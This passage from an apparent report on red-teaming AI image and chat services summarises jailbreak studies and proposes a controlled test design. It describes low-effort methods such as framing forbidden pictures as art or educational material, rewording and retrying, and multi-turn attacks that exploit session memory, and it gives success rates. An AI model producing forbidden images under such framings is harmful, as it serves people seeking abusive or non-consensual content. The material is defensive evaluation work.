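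Automation may help human attackers as well. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), a study of attack challenges on text models, found that only 3% to 5% of users automated their attacks. Those who did succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The users who automated their attacks may already have been more skilled.

Attackers can get forbidden pictures from image services without a search program or access to the models' internals. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of presenting a forbidden picture in ordinary language, for example as art or educational material. They made 150 attempts with each on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, and success rates ranged from 49% to 74%.

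In a separate test on Stable Diffusion with four tries per prompt, the best of these methods succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the best optimized attack. The other four methods succeeded between 36% and 50% of the time. Expert attackers had an advantage in this test, but simple prompts often worked.

"Low effort" describes the prompts, which the researchers wrote themselves. Someone without their experience might need many attempts to think of one that works. Some pictures counted as failures, such as artistic nudes, might be allowed under a company's rules. The two studies' very different standards for a harmful picture may help explain why the rates are so much higher than those of Kharlapenko and colleagues, whose trained attack program produced confirmed explicit nudity for only 3% to 13% of prompts on three commercial services.

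### Why artificial tests are still useful

A log of real misuse can't replace a controlled test. The X data show what users asked for and received, but not how Grok would have responded to the same requests with a different filter. With a scripted test, a tester can find this out by sending identical messages before and after changing the filter. Testers can also examine a weakness before any user has found it, which is when a fix does the most good.

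Cost is another reason. Li, Han and colleagues estimate that human testing is orders of magnitude more expensive than the automated attacks of the time. At 30 minutes per request, a person could need 120 hours to try each of their 240 requests once against a single defense. A program can repeat the whole set every time a developer changes a filter.

Automated tests also spare people from looking at disturbing material. Fontana and colleagues had only one person review the flagged conversations, to limit how many people saw them. This made the labels less certain, because nobody else could catch that person's mistakes.

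Testing with an unrealistically strong attacker is sometimes the right choice. If a guardrail withstands a program with unlimited retries and full knowledge of the defense, ordinary users are unlikely to get past it with the same kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. The success rate in such a test is therefore not the share of real attempts that would succeed.

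### What testers may legally generate

In the United States and Britain, it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones, and neither country has a general exemption for researchers. Because a successful test would create an illegal image, independent testers can't measure this risk by attempting the attack and counting the results. A benchmark that leaves out this category gives no evidence that a service is safe in that respect.

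In November 2025, the British government announced plans to let authorized AI companies and child-protection organizations test models for this ability. A newspaper or university team could not rely on such an arrangement without its own authorization. A developer can test the input filter without generating images by disconnecting the image model and checking whether the filter blocks the request, but this doesn't test the output filter or show what the model would have generated.

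Other kinds of testing may be lawful but break a company's terms. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public data from large platforms. When X declined, they collected public conversations through ten accounts created for the purpose, which they acknowledge probably violated the platform's rules. Li, Han and colleagues had permission to attack the one closed system in their study. Before publishing their conversations, they removed the chatbots' answers and had lawyers check the dataset against US export controls.

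Testers can't ethically imitate every attacker. For example, they can't take a stranger's photo from social media and sexualize it to see whether the guardrail works. Photos of adult volunteers who have agreed to the exact edit are a reasonable substitute, because the service can't detect their consent and should treat their photos like any others.

### A worked test design

The following design combines realistic attackers with the controls needed to interpret the results. It is meant to measure how well one chat service resists multi-turn jailbreaks and how much of any weakness comes from session memory.

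The testers first write descriptions of 120 target pictures based on the service's published rules, leaving out anything illegal to make. Twenty of the targets involve photos of adult volunteers. The testers don't drop a target based on whether the service refuses or allows a plain request for it. They pair each target with a harmless picture that needs the same kinds of edits, to control for editing ability.

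Every method gets 12 messages per target, and a retry after a refusal counts as a message.

| Method | How it uses the 12 messages |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 12 attempts, each in a new session |
| Fixed script | A four-message conversation, run three times |
| Adaptive program with memory | One conversation, or several if it chooses to restart |
| Adaptive program without memory | Each message in a new session, with no earlier pictures uploaded |
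| Experienced tester | Free choice, within 30 minutes |
| Ordinary user | Free choice, within 30 minutes |

The program and the human attackers may stop as soon as they think they have succeeded. Judges who don't know which method was used then rate every picture and each conversation as a whole. People also check a random sample of the pictures that an automatic judge rated harmless.

The four automated methods need at most 5,760 messages (4 methods × 120 targets × 12 messages). The human attempts take the most work, up to 120 hours if one experienced tester and one ordinary user try each target. Twelve people could each attempt 20 different targets, so that nobody learns from an earlier try at the same picture.

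In an invented example, the plain request succeeds for 12 of the 120 targets, the program without memory for 27, and the program with memory for 42. Rewording and retrying add 15 successes, and session memory adds another 15. The advantage of memory is 12.5 percentage points. If 21 targets succeed only with memory and 6 only without it, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the advantage.

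Testers wrote the harmless twins, so the twins alone would not give a realistic rate of wrongful refusals. The design also needs several hundred ordinary editing conversations from users who have agreed to share them. The detector that Sheta and colleagues tested looked far more accurate on invented chats than on real ones.

To measure the effect of penalties, the testers do a separate run in which they give the adaptive program a fixed number of accounts, keep the service's normal limits in place, and record how many harmful pictures it gets before each account is suspended. They should arrange this with the company if its terms forbid multiple accounts. Mixing these results with the main comparison would make it impossible to tell whether a low count of harmful pictures came from a strong filter or a quick suspension.

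The testers repeat the study after one month and again after three, each time using 60 of the original targets and 60 new ones drawn at random from the same pool. A success rate that falls only for the old targets suggests a narrow patch, like the one Mindgard suspected in ChatGPT. The testers also repeat the harmless conversations each time to see whether the service has become stricter overall.
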